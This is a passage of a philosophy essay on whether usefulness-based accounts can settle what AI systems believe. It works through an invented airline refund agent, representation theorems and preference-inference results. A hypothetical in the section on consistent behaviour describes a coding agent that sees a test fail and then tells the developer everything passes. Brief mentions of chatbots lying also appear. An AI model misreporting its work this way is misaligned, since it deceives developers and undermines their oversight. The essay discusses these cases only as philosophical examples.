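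How much an attribution adds also depends on the rival description, the one the interpreter would use instead. Jonathan Bennett suggested a way of choosing it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. We can unify them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat should fail this condition, because one mechanism explains every movement of its switch. Bennett's condition rules out some attributions, but applying it requires deciding when an explanation counts as single. *Deflating Deflationism* adds that a description is a rival only if accepting it means rejecting the attribution. "It's just multiplying matrices" may not qualify, since few people think that a description of someone's neurons competes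 with a description of their beliefs.

The interpreter must also choose which behaviour to test the attribution against. She could look at what a system says, what it does, or both, in familiar situations or new ones. *Deflating Deflationism* illustrates the difficulty using stories that test whether a language model can keep track of a character's false belief. If the model was trained on many such stories, changing the characters' names hardly makes a new test. The paper concedes that how much novelty a fair test needs is a murky theoretical question.

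Which beliefs an interpreter attributes may also depend on the interpreter's own knowledge and resources. Dennett points out that expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed randomly. Novices find both boards equally hard. Dennett holds that the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, so an interpretationist could ignore the novice and ask what an ideal interpreter would find. But an interpreter with unlimited computing power could predict everything from the physical stance and would gain nothing by attributing beliefs. The ideal interpreter therefore has to be able to notice the pattern, but with limited enough computing power that it still needs the pattern to make predictions.

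The last parameter is the standard of rationality. Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downward "as circumstances dictate". It is especially unclear how far to revise for systems that make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. *Deflating Deflationism* calls a closely related difficulty the specificity problem. A very fine-grained account of belief might require the discomfort people typically feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, while a very coarse-grained one might attribute beliefs to any system that makes simple assertions, including a basic chatbot.

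### An invented example

In an invented example, an airline's agent reads refund claims and pays or refuses each one. The airline wants to know whether the agent believes that passengers are entitled to a refund when a strike cancels their flight. An auditor attributes this belief to the agent, together with a desire to pay what the airline owes, and correctly predicts 80 of 100 past decisions. A colleague correctly predicts 77 using the simple stimulus-response rule that the agent pays if the claim contains the word "strike". Tossing a coin would correctly predict about 50.

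Attributing the belief gains 30 correct predictions over the coin and removes 60 percent of the errors, but it gains three over the colleague's rule and removes 13 percent of the errors. If an attribution has to gain at least ten correct predictions to be useful enough, the agent has the belief when the baseline is the coin and lacks it when the baseline is the rule, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

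The gap of three could be luck. If the auditor and her colleague disagreed about 13 of the claims and she was right about eight, 13 coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. A larger sample would settle whether the gap was luck, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about the baseline. If the rates were still 80 and 77 percent after a million decisions, everyone would know how much the attribution added to the rule, but they still wouldn't know whether that was enough.

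Most passengers caught in a strike use the word "strike", so the two methods make similar predictions on ordinary claims. The auditor therefore writes 100 claims of a kind the agent has rarely seen. Some describe a strike in other words, such as "the cabin crew walked out", and others concern a bird strike or a lightning strike. She predicts 70 of the agent's decisions correctly by attributing the belief and 52 by using the rule. Attributing the belief is less accurate here than on ordinary claims, but its advantage over the rule has grown from three correct predictions to 18.

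| Claims | Belief | Rule | Coin | Beats the coin by 10? | Beats the rule by 10? | At least 75 correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 77 | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 52 | 50 | Yes | Yes | No |

All three standards in the table are plausible, but they disagree on each set of claims. Combining the two sets does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the proportions, which someone has to choose. If a fraction *w* of the claims are unfamiliar, the average gain over the rule is 3(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 3 + 15*w*, predictions per hundred. This reaches the required ten when *w* is about 0.47. The agent therefore has the belief if half the claims are unfamiliar, when the gain is 10.5, but lacks it if only one in ten is, when the gain is 4.5. The second mix may be closer to what the airline receives.

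The remaining parameters can change the verdict too. Suppose that in eight of the auditor's 20 misses on familiar claims, the agent had misread a date. If the standard of rationality allows for such slips, she can count those decisions as consistent with the belief, and her score rises to 88, 11 more than the rule's. An engineer with a large budget might train a second program to imitate the agent and predict 95 of every 100 decisions on both sets, without mentioning beliefs. The auditor could object that this program is too expensive or too complicated to be a fair rival, but that would set a limit on the interpreter's resources.

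An instrumentalist could reasonably say that the unfamiliar claims should count for more, because they are the ones for which the two descriptions give different predictions, and they matter in practice. If the agent has the belief, correcting the policy document it reads should change its decisions about strikes however the passenger describes them. If it is reacting to a word, the correction may do little, and passengers on planes that hit birds will keep getting refunds. This is a good reason not to rely on familiar claims alone, but it does not determine how unfamiliar the test claims should be. They could become so strange that the belief predicted the agent's decisions no better than the rule.

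### Vagueness, relativity, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Vagueness does not fully explain the disagreement between the auditor and her colleague. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does for a man with some hair. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, describes how people typically respond to such cases. As the cases change, their opinion weakens and then the contrary opinion strengthens, but they neither fall silent nor agree that there is no fact of the matter. The auditor and her colleague, by contrast, can each be fully confident, because each has a clear standard and the agent clearly meets hers and clearly fails his. "Useful enough" is also vague, but they would still disagree if it were replaced with "a gain of exactly ten".

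Their disagreement is closer to relativity to an interpreter. Whether a shop is nearby depends on who is asking, but the answer may be quite definite once we know where that person is and how far they are willing to walk. Similarly, whether attributing the belief to the agent is useful enough depends on what the interpreter compares the attribution with, what she can compute and which claims she cares about.

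Belief attribution is underdetermined when the evidence fits several incompatible attributions equally well. The agent might pay after strikes because it believes the airline owes the money, or because it wants to please passengers and believes the airline owes them nothing. Further evidence might show which attribution is correct. Belief attribution is indeterminate when no evidence could show this, because there is no fact about which attribution is correct.

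The argument depends only on relativity, in a broad sense that covers the choice of baseline and test as well as the interpreter. It would work even if every term had a sharp boundary and all the evidence were in. It also doesn't assume that there is no fact about what the agent believes, so a representationalist can accept all four premises and add that a state inside the agent settles the matter. An instrumentalist cannot appeal to such a state. If usefulness is all there is to belief, and nothing makes one measure of usefulness the right one, then what the agent believes is indeterminate when the measures disagree.

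Dennett would object to making belief depend on the interpreter. *The intentional stance*, a course page, reproduces a passage in which he imagines a Martian who can chart the physical path of everything on Earth but has no concept of belief. The Martian would marvel when an Earthling's simple prediction about people came true. As with the chess computer in the Game of Life, the pattern is there whether or not an observer looks for it.

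This is a good reply to anyone who thinks beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder, but it helps less with the refund agent, where both patterns are real by Dennett's own test. A plain record of the familiar claims takes one bit per decision. If the errors are independent, listing the exceptions to the auditor's predictions takes about 0.72 bits per decision, and listing the exceptions to the keyword rule about 0.78, so over a long enough series both descriptions save space. In *Is any pattern nonreal?* (2026), McAllister recalls criticising an earlier account of scientific data on similar grounds, because it gave no coherent way to tell which of the many patterns in the data are evidence of a phenomenon.

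### Human beliefs are inexact too

Premise 1 may seem to set a stricter standard for machines than we apply to people. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued since *In-Between Believing* (2001) that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* considers people who sincerely endorse a claim whenever they think about it, but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions conflict with it. Someone might affirm with complete conviction that all races are equally intelligent, yet repeatedly act as though their own were superior. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. He argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that an account based on dispositions suits such cases particularly well, because a person can have some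 of the dispositions that typically go with a belief and lack others.

The blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes a similar point in a comic dialogue. A speaker presents work on how language models make decisions, and someone in the audience objects that the models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent, because the beliefs a researcher finds depend on how the researcher elicits them. When the objection continues, the speaker offers to call the models' beliefs "subjective distributions" instead, and the audience objects to "subjective".

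Language can also make a belief look more exact than it is. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer wanted some beans, not a particular number, but would have to name one if pressed. Dennett thinks conversation often makes us state our convictions more exactly than we hold them. A tester who asks the refund agent whether its rule covers strikes by a contractor's baggage handlers will probably get a definite answer, but the agent may have had no view on the question before she asked.

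These observations make it unreasonable to expect a verdict about every proposition, but premise 1 requires one only in the cases that decisions depend on. "In between" could be a good verdict in those cases if the specification says when to give it, which means fixing two boundaries rather than one. When a court decides what a defendant knew, it often also asks what a reasonable person would have known. Courts would have less need for this substitute if the everyday concept of belief were exact enough for their purposes.

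Even if the concept of belief is equally inexact for people and AI systems, the inexactness affects the verdict much more often when a system's abilities are uneven. A clerk who pays refunds after strikes will almost certainly recognise that "the cabin crew walked out" describes a strike, and won't pay for a bird strike just because the word "strike" appears. Her behaviour on familiar claims is therefore a good guide to her behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and most reasonable settings of the parameters give the same verdict about what she believes. Nobody can assume that an AI system is this consistent without testing it.

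### Degrees of belief

One could ask how much a system has a belief instead of whether it has one. This question has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can be about the system's credence in a proposition, which for the refund agent may be 0.9 or 0.6. It can also be about how much the system is like a typical believer, whatever its credence. An agent that reliably acts as though a strike had a 60 percent chance of cancelling a flight has a moderate credence, but it may be very much like a typical believer with that credence.

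Appealing to credence does not remove the need for a threshold. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* explains that a natural way to connect belief and credence is to say that someone believes a proposition if their credence in it is above some threshold, which may be fixed or may be vague and depend on the context. An airline that wants to know whether its chatbot lied still has to choose a threshold. It could avoid the word "believes" and write a rule about credences, but someone would have to infer them from the chatbot's behaviour, which again requires assumptions about what the chatbot wants and how rational it is.

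Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, prefers a graded account of belief with several dimensions, which he suggests might include how responsive a state is to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. He notes that human beliefs vary in these respects. Religious convictions are often deeply held and bound up with a person's identity, while a belief about where one left one's glasses comes and goes with little effect. On this account, a language model could have states that resemble human beliefs in only some respects, and both kinds of state could differ from those of a chess computer, which concern only the game.

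A profile of this kind is more informative than a yes or no, and it would stop people from arguing about whether an emotionless state can be a belief. But the open parameters affect the scores too. If we score the refund agent's belief by the proportion of errors it removes, it gets 60 percent against the coin, 13 percent against the keyword rule on familiar claims and 37.5 percent against the rule on unfamiliar ones. Even if people agree on the scores, one system may respond better to evidence while another draws more of the right inferences. Anyone deciding whether either system breached the contract would have to weigh these dimensions against each other.

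### Letting the purpose decide

Schwitzgebel defends inexact criteria. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he introduces the term "belief\*" for a state defined like belief but without requiring consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes\* a proposition if it consistently affirms it when asked, often relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, commonly draws the obvious conclusions, and maintains this pattern unless it receives new evidence. Schwitzgebel calls the imprecision of these conditions "a feature, not a bug". He doubts that any bright-line criterion would work and recommends attributions that are good enough for the purposes at hand.

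His example of a hospital robot shows how well this can work. Staff want to know whether the robot "knows" where a patient's pills are, because if it does, it will go straight to the right drawer instead of searching. A nurse who needs the pills in the next five minutes has no use for a more exact account, because her purpose determines which behaviour matters and roughly how reliable the robot must be.

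The purpose can also settle the refund example. A manager who wants to forecast next month's payments cares about familiar claims, for which the keyword rule is nearly as accurate as attributing the belief and is easier to apply. Someone preparing the airline for an unusual kind of strike should give more weight to unfamiliar claims and will find the belief much more useful. The two people do not disagree, because they have different purposes, just as a shop can be near one person and far from another.

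This seems to be the best answer to the argument for everyday engineering. But if it is meant to defend premise 2's "useful enough" as a specification, it concedes premise 4's point, since the setting comes from the user and not from instrumentalism. It also works less well when several people need a single verdict. If the chatbot tells a passenger something false, the airline wants to avoid liability, the passenger wants compensation, and a regulator wants to discourage deception. Each purpose could favour a different baseline, and the airline has a motive to choose one on which the chatbot had no belief that it could contradict. Even a shared purpose may be too general. Wanting to find out whether the chatbot lies does not determine whether a tester should require a gain of ten predictions or five.

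An institution can deal with this by choosing the standard in advance. Shevlin thinks that whether a language model deliberately deceives is a question more about the norms of interpretation people apply to each other, and eventually to AI systems, than about the metaphysics of mind. He points out that legal practice often uses operational criteria and institutional aims to set standards for free will and causation, without waiting for philosophers to settle what these are. He would apply labels such as "deceit" only to stable patterns of behaviour that hold across contexts. The airline's contract could likewise set its standard by naming the rival description, the set of test claims and the required gain before anyone runs the test. Testers could then agree on the result. The test would be exact because of these choices, and a contract that made different ones could give a different result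 for the same chatbot.

### A core of consistent behaviour

Premise 3 would matter less if reasonable settings disagreed only about unimportant beliefs. Chalmers argues that we can interpret a language model if its behaviour has a core of consistency, even though the model will lack quasi-beliefs in domains where it is too inconsistent. Schwitzgebel found both situations in systems he tried in March 2025. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it began one answer with iron and ended it with cobalt. He concluded that it probably had no belief\* about this. For widely shared knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found language models very stable and good at drawing the relevant inferences.

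This suggests a cautious rule that attributes a belief to a system only if every reasonable setting of the parameters supports it, denies the belief only if every reasonable setting rejects it, and otherwise gives no verdict. The rule resembles McCarthy's proposal that a machine believes only what every reasonably good scheme of attribution assigns to it. It would attribute the belief about Paris to a good language model, and it would give no verdict about the refund agent and strikes.

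Critics can answer that decisions tend to depend on the cases in which instrumentalism gives no verdict. People don't go to court over whether a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France. Disputes arise over new policies, ambiguous instructions and situations in which the system had something to gain by appearing ignorant, where its behaviour is likely to be inconsistent or hard to interpret. This is often true, but some important cases are clear. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, reads the message that it failed, spends ten minutes trying to repair the code, sees the test fail again and then tells the developer that everything passes. On any sensible choice of baseline, range and threshold, the agent believed that the test had failed, so instrumentalists can settle this case without an exact criterion.

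Premise 3 is therefore true of some decisions and false of others, and only testing can show how many there are of each. The cautious rule also depends on someone deciding which settings are reasonable. If these include the engineer's program that predicts 95 percent of decisions, attributing a belief may never improve on the best rival, and even the core could disappear.

### Unsuitable as a specification and false as a theory

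A theory can be true without being exact enough to settle particular cases. Being an adult may well be a matter of maturity, but nobody could use this to decide whether a contract signed by a particular seventeen-year-old is binding. Many countries set the age at eighteen because their courts needed a definite answer, not because people become mature on that birthday. A criterion can also be exact but false. If the criterion were that a system believes whatever it says in its first reply on a Monday, testers would reach the same verdict every time, but they would have to count a chatbot playing a pirate as believing that it owns a ship.

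So the argument does not refute instrumentalism about belief. That would take a different objection, such as DeVita's complaint that instrumentalism attributes too many mental states. He thinks that saying a robot vacuum wants to survey a flat for dust may make sense of what it does but does not track reality. Fixing every open parameter would not answer him, because an exact test of usefulness might still attribute desires to the vacuum.

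The argument is a bigger problem for interpretationism than for strict instrumentalism. A strict instrumentalist can let the manager use the keyword rule and the auditor use the belief attribution, since neither is trying to state a further fact about the agent. An interpretationist has to say what follows when the agent can be interpreted as having the belief by one reasonable standard but not by another. She could make belief relative to a standard, argue that one standard is correct, or accept that in such cases there is no fact about whether the agent has the belief. Dennett had already accepted something close to the last option for people.

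## One pattern of behaviour, several sets of beliefs

The auditor and her colleague disagreed about the refund agent because they measured usefulness differently. Agreeing on the baseline, the test claims and the threshold would end that dispute. But two interpreters who agree on all three can still attribute different beliefs to the same system and predict its behaviour equally well, as long as they also attribute different desires.

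Suppose Ines takes an umbrella to work. She may think that rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but be wearing a suit she especially wants to keep dry. Her choice is evidence about her belief and desire together, and a change in one can offset a change in the other, leaving the choice the same.

### Measuring belief by choices

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey looked for a way to separate an agent's beliefs from her desires using her choices alone. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes his problem as one of untangling what each contributes to those choices. In a passage reproduced in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*, Ramsey remarked that telling someone to believe a proposition to a certain degree is not very enlightening unless we know what a belief of that degree is.

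Ramsey began with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, which he called ethically neutral. Suppose Ines doesn't care how a coin lands. She prefers a concert ticket to a book, but she is indifferent between two bets, one giving her the ticket for heads and the book for tails, the other the reverse. If *b* is her credence in heads, and *t* and *k* are the values of the ticket and the book, then

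*bt* + (1 − *b*)*k* = *bk* + (1 − *b*)*t*

This simplifies to (2*b* − 1)(*t* − *k*) = 0. Since the ticket and the book differ in value, *b* must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the same derivation in general form.

We can then use the coin to compare differences in value. If Ines is indifferent between a bet that gives her *A* for heads and *D* for tails and one that gives her *B* for heads and *C* for tails, the gap in value for her between *A* and *B* equals the gap between *C* and *D*. Enough of these comparisons put all the prizes on one scale, which we can use to work out her other credences. Suppose a bet gives her a prize worth 10 if her train is late and nothing otherwise. If the least she would accept in exchange for the bet is a guaranteed prize worth 7, her credence that the train will be late is 0.7.

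The method has to assume something about desire before it can measure belief. If the bets were on the weather instead of the coin, with a raincoat in place of the ticket, the raincoat might be worth two units more than the book if it rained but only one unit more if it didn't. Ines would then be indifferent between the two bets when her credence in rain was one third, because ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. An interpreter who assumed that the weather made no difference to the value of the prizes would conclude that her credence was one half.

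Leonard Savage turned this approach into a general theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated each option as an act, which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Philosophers call a result like this a representation theorem. It seems to provide what an instrumentalist needs, since it derives exact credences from choices without referring to anything inside the person.

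### The umbrella

Suppose taking the umbrella is worth +2 to Ines if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. If her credence in rain is 0.5, the expected value of taking it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so she takes it.

Now suppose her credence in rain is 0.8, and taking the umbrella is worth only +1.25 if it rains and −2.5 if it doesn't, because she hates carrying it for nothing. The expected value is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × (−2.5), which is also 0.5. A third attribution, in which she doubts it will rain but dreads getting soaked, gives the same result.

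| Credence in rain | Value if it rains | Value if it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | +1.25 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | +5 | −0.625 | 0.5 |

One rule produces all the rivals. Let *p*(*s*) be the original credence in state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) the original value of act *a* in that state. For any rival credence *p*′ that is above zero wherever *p* is, set

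*u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) *p*(*s*) / *p*′(*s*)

Then *p*′(*s*)*u*′(*a*, *s*) equals *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) in every state, so every act keeps its expected value, including acts nobody has yet offered her. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a version of this rule and concludes that infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. If believing that it will rain requires a credence above 0.7, Ines believes it only on the second attribution. On the third, she believes it will stay dry.

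New evidence may not separate the rival attributions, even though people with different credences usually react differently to what they learn. Suppose that on both of the first two attributions, Ines believes the morning sky is dark on 60 percent of the days when it later rains and 20 percent of the days when it doesn't. If she sees a dark sky, her credence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first attribution and from 0.8 to about 0.92 on the second. The expected value of taking the umbrella becomes 1.25 on the first and about 0.96 on the second, so she takes it on both. If the sky is clear, her credence falls to one third on the first and two thirds on the second. The expected value is then exactly 0 on both, so on either attribution she won't mind whether she takes it.

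The two attributions rank all acts in the same order however much evidence arrives. Let *L*(*s*) be the probability of the evidence in state *s*, which is the same on both attributions. Let *Z* be the sum of *p*(*s*)*L*(*s*) over all states, and *Z*′ the sum of *p*′(*s*)*L*(*s*). After both credences are updated by Bayes' rule, the expected value of every act on the rival attribution is *Z*/*Z*′ times its expected value on the original. This factor is positive and the same for every act, so it doesn't change their order.

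However, the factor is the same for every act only if the acts don't affect which state occurs. Bringing an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but driving carefully affects whether there is an accident. When acts do affect the state, *Z* and *Z*′ can differ from act to act, and evidence may change the ranking on one attribution but not on the other. Karni mentions that an insurer who describes a customer's present preferences correctly, but with the wrong credences and values, may predict the wrong preferences once new information arrives. The insurer may then offer a policy that the customer accepts but that doesn't give him the intended reason to take care. Most AI agents affect the things they have beliefs about, so their behaviour might reveal more than Ines's umbrella does.

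### Savage's requirement and its critics

Savage's theorem can give a unique credence because it requires a consequence to have the same value in every state. Suppose Ines is indifferent between receiving £10 if it rains and receiving £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to her in either case, her credence in rain is 0.5. The attribution with a credence of 0.8 can also explain her indifference, but only by making £10 worth four times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one, which Savage's requirement rules out.

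Karni calls the requirement a convention. The axioms concern only preferences, and Ines has the same preferences on either attribution, so the requirement does not follow from them. Under one axiom, roughly, replacing a worse consequence with a better one never makes an act worse. The rival attribution satisfies this axiom because £10 is better than nothing in any weather, and no axiom specifies how much better it must be. So no choice Ines made could show that the requirement is false of her, though it might be false if, for example, she wants the money for an outdoor market that closes when it rains.

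Paying her for accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal this either. Suppose someone asks for her probability of rain and fines her in proportion to the square of her error. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she does best on average by reporting her real credence. But if her credence is 0.8 and money is worth four times as much to her on a dry day, her best report is 0.5, the same as for someone whose credence is 0.5 and who values money equally in any weather.

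Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the "unique" probability depends on what one treats as having constant value. In a simplified version of their example, a euro will be worth either £1 or 50p tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting £10 in the first case and £10 in the second. If pounds have a constant value for her, her credence in the first case is one half. But she will also be indifferent between €10 in the first case and €20 in the second, since each is worth £10. If euros have a constant value for her, and €20 is worth twice as much to her as €10, her credence in the first case is two thirds. Her choices are the same either way, so they don't show which currency to treat as constant.

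*Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) raises a related objection about the acts. It criticises Savage for assuming, without listing it among his postulates, that any consequence possible in one state could occur in all of them. For Ines, this would include being soaked by the rain on a day when it doesn't rain, and it's hard to see what choice would show how much she would dislike that.

Karni thinks that a richer set of choices can avoid the convention. He considers people who choose an action, such as a diet, together with a bet on an outcome, such as having a heart attack, and who can make both depend on a signal, such as a blood test. Because the action affects the outcome, he can identify bets whose payoffs exactly compensate for how good or bad the outcome is, and so derive unique credences. This is progress, but he still needs an assumption about desire, though a weaker one than Savage's.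 One of his axioms requires that, given an outcome, the strength of a person's preferences between payoffs doesn't depend on the action or the signal. An interpreter who lets values vary with the action and the signal can apply the umbrella rule again and match every choice with different credences.

### When the agent may be irrational

All these attributions assume that Ines chooses well, given her beliefs and desires. Researchers who want AI systems to learn people's preferences from their behaviour cannot assume this, because people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what can be inferred from an agent's behaviour when nobody knows how rational the agent is.

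In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and so can predict everything the person does. The observer only has to divide the policy into a reward function and a planner.

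Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any account of what the person wants. A machine that infers the wrong reward function and maximises it may do badly by the real one. They adapt an earlier result, which implies that whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

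Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help much here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose Ines's policy is to take an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. The following explanations are all about as short as any explanation of it can be:

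- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply produces the policy.
- She wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes, and she does what she most wants at each moment.
- She wants only to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and at each moment she does what she least wants.

A program for any of these needs little more than the policy itself. Every other explanation also has to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible explanation creates another rival. If the sensible explanation is that Ines wants to stay dry and is fairly good at it, the reversed one is that she wants to get wet and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve that. The two reversals cancel out and add very little to the program's length.

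They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the three degenerate ones. In support, they point out that a full account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that nobody has yet found a simple method for deriving such an account from behaviour. These points show that the sensible explanation is long, but it could still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is complicated too. If so, a strict preference for short programs would favour it over its reversed version, which is only a few symbols longer. Since the length of a program depends on the programming language, another language could remove even this advantage. It would be strange if whether Ines wants to stay dry depended on such a small difference.

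Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which desires are likely, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is being irrational.

These explanations all make the same predictions, which is a problem for anyone who tests attributions by their predictive success. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts the intentional stance, whose purpose is prediction, with a stance for finding out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences. Someone could use the intentional stance to predict people's behaviour perfectly and still not know what they prefer.

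### Extending the result to beliefs

The theorem is about desires and does not represent beliefs separately. False beliefs, like forgetfulness, count as part of the planner. Extending it to beliefs requires dividing the planner into the agent's credences and a rule that turns credences and values into choices. If any rule is allowed, the one-line proof works again, because for any policy, credences and values, there is a rule that ignores the credences and values and produces the policy.

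Most interpretationists could reject this version, since a system whose choices ignore its credences hardly acts on its beliefs. But if the rule must maximise expected value, the problem from the umbrella example returns, because the credences can still vary as long as the values vary with them. An observer who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour therefore has to make assumptions about both rationality and desires. Savage's theorem makes them through its axioms and the fixed value of consequences.

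An appendix to the paper gives an example in which belief and desire vary together. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. Her call is rational on either of two explanations. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she is winning. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and conclude from his confidence that he has the better cards.

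This case is easier to settle than the umbrella case. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, one could observe Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. If she sees that his cards are worse than hers, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants him to win. This test distinguishes the two accounts, assuming that she wants the same thing in both hands and acts on it. No such test can distinguish the rescaled attributions in the umbrella case, because the rescaling works equally well for whatever Ines does next. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at the procedure Alice follows, which would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the observer knows what the parts of the procedure stand for.

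### What a robot vacuum believes about a sofa

Even an interpreter who knows how confident a system is may not know what it is confident about. Suppose there is a sofa by the living-room wall, and a robot vacuum's map marks the rectangle it occupies as blocked. The vacuum might believe that there is a sofa there, that there is an obstacle there, or that its bumper will be pressed if it enters the rectangle. The interpreter can adjust the vacuum's desires to fit the belief, such as a desire to avoid obstacles or a desire to keep its bumper from being pressed. All three attributions then predict that the vacuum will drive round the rectangle.

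Some experiments would help distinguish these beliefs. If the owner replaces the sofa with a bookcase of the same size and the vacuum behaves as before, it probably had no belief about sofas in particular. If she disconnects the bumper and the vacuum still avoids the rectangle, then either its belief is about obstacles or it hasn't detected that the bumper is disconnected. Each test leaves finer distinctions open, such as whether the vacuum represents an object or only a region of floor it can't enter. One could answer, as McCarthy did about his thermostat, that these distinctions belong to our language and not to the machine. But then the English sentence "the vacuum believes there is an obstacle by the wall" is more specific than the belief it reports.

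These distinctions can matter to the owner. If the vacuum's belief is about sofas, she might expect it to treat a sleeping dog differently from a sofa. If the belief is about blocked floor, she should expect the vacuum to mark the dog on the map and keep avoiding that spot after the dog has left.

### Quine and Davidson on harmless differences

W. V. O. Quine thought that indeterminacy of this kind also affects people. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable adjustments to the rest of the translation, either meaning would fit everything the speakers say. Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct. He thought people could still translate successfully, because either translation would work.

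Davidson was equally untroubled that different sets of beliefs can fit the same behaviour. An interpreter who attributes different beliefs to a speaker can compensate by attributing different meanings or desires, which Davidson compared to switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

The comparison works well for some rivals. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, who replaced every credence *p* with 9*p* + 1. Ines's credence of 0.5 in rain becomes 5.5, which isn't a probability. But if we also change the rule for combining credences with values, subtracting each value once after multiplying, the umbrella gets (5.5 × 2 − 2) + (5.5 × (−1) + 1) = 4.5. This is nine times its original expected value, and the value of every other act is multiplied by nine too. The paper defends structural realism, the view that credences are real psychological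 quantities that help to cause preferences, but that different numbers can represent the same credences. On this view, Zynda's numbers describe the same state of mind as the usual ones.

A conversion between temperature scales turns each temperature into exactly one other, but the rival attribution, with a credence of 0.8, can't be reached by such a conversion. In the umbrella case, Ines has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, and the rival turns the first into 0.8 and the second into 0.2. No formula that takes only the credence as input could do this. Her values have the same problem, since £10 becomes two different amounts depending on the weather. For the structural realist, the rival therefore describes a person with a different psychology who makes the same choices.

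It is less clear what an instrumentalist should say. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses the name "constructivists" for those who treat preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way of describing patterns in them. For constructivists, all the attributions in the umbrella table are equivalent descriptions of Ines. That view is consistent, and it causes no problem for predicting what she will do, but it doesn't help someone who asks only about her belief. An airline can't find out whether its chatbot lied by learning that 0.8 with one set of values is equivalent to 0.5 with another. Quine and Davidson are right that some differences between rival attributions don't matter, such as the difference between "sofa" and "undetached sofa part" for an owner who just wants a clean floor. But their reply doesn't cover decisions that depend on belief alone.

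### Lewis on charity and naturalness

David Lewis thought that the right constraints would rule out most rival interpretations. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) he proposed, among other principles, a principle of charity, on which an interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that a person with the subject's history ought to have, or at least might reasonably have. If Ines has just read a forecast that gives a 50 percent chance of rain, charity favours a credence of 0.5 over 0.8. It also rules out the explanation that she wants to get wet and keeps failing.

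Lewis later added naturalness, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that natural properties mark real similarities between things, while others are arbitrary combinations, and that an interpretation is better if the contents it assigns are about natural properties. For instance, everything the vacuum has done so far fits the belief that the rectangle is blocked and equally fits the belief that it is blocked until the end of next year and clear afterwards. By this criterion, the first belief is the better one to attribute.

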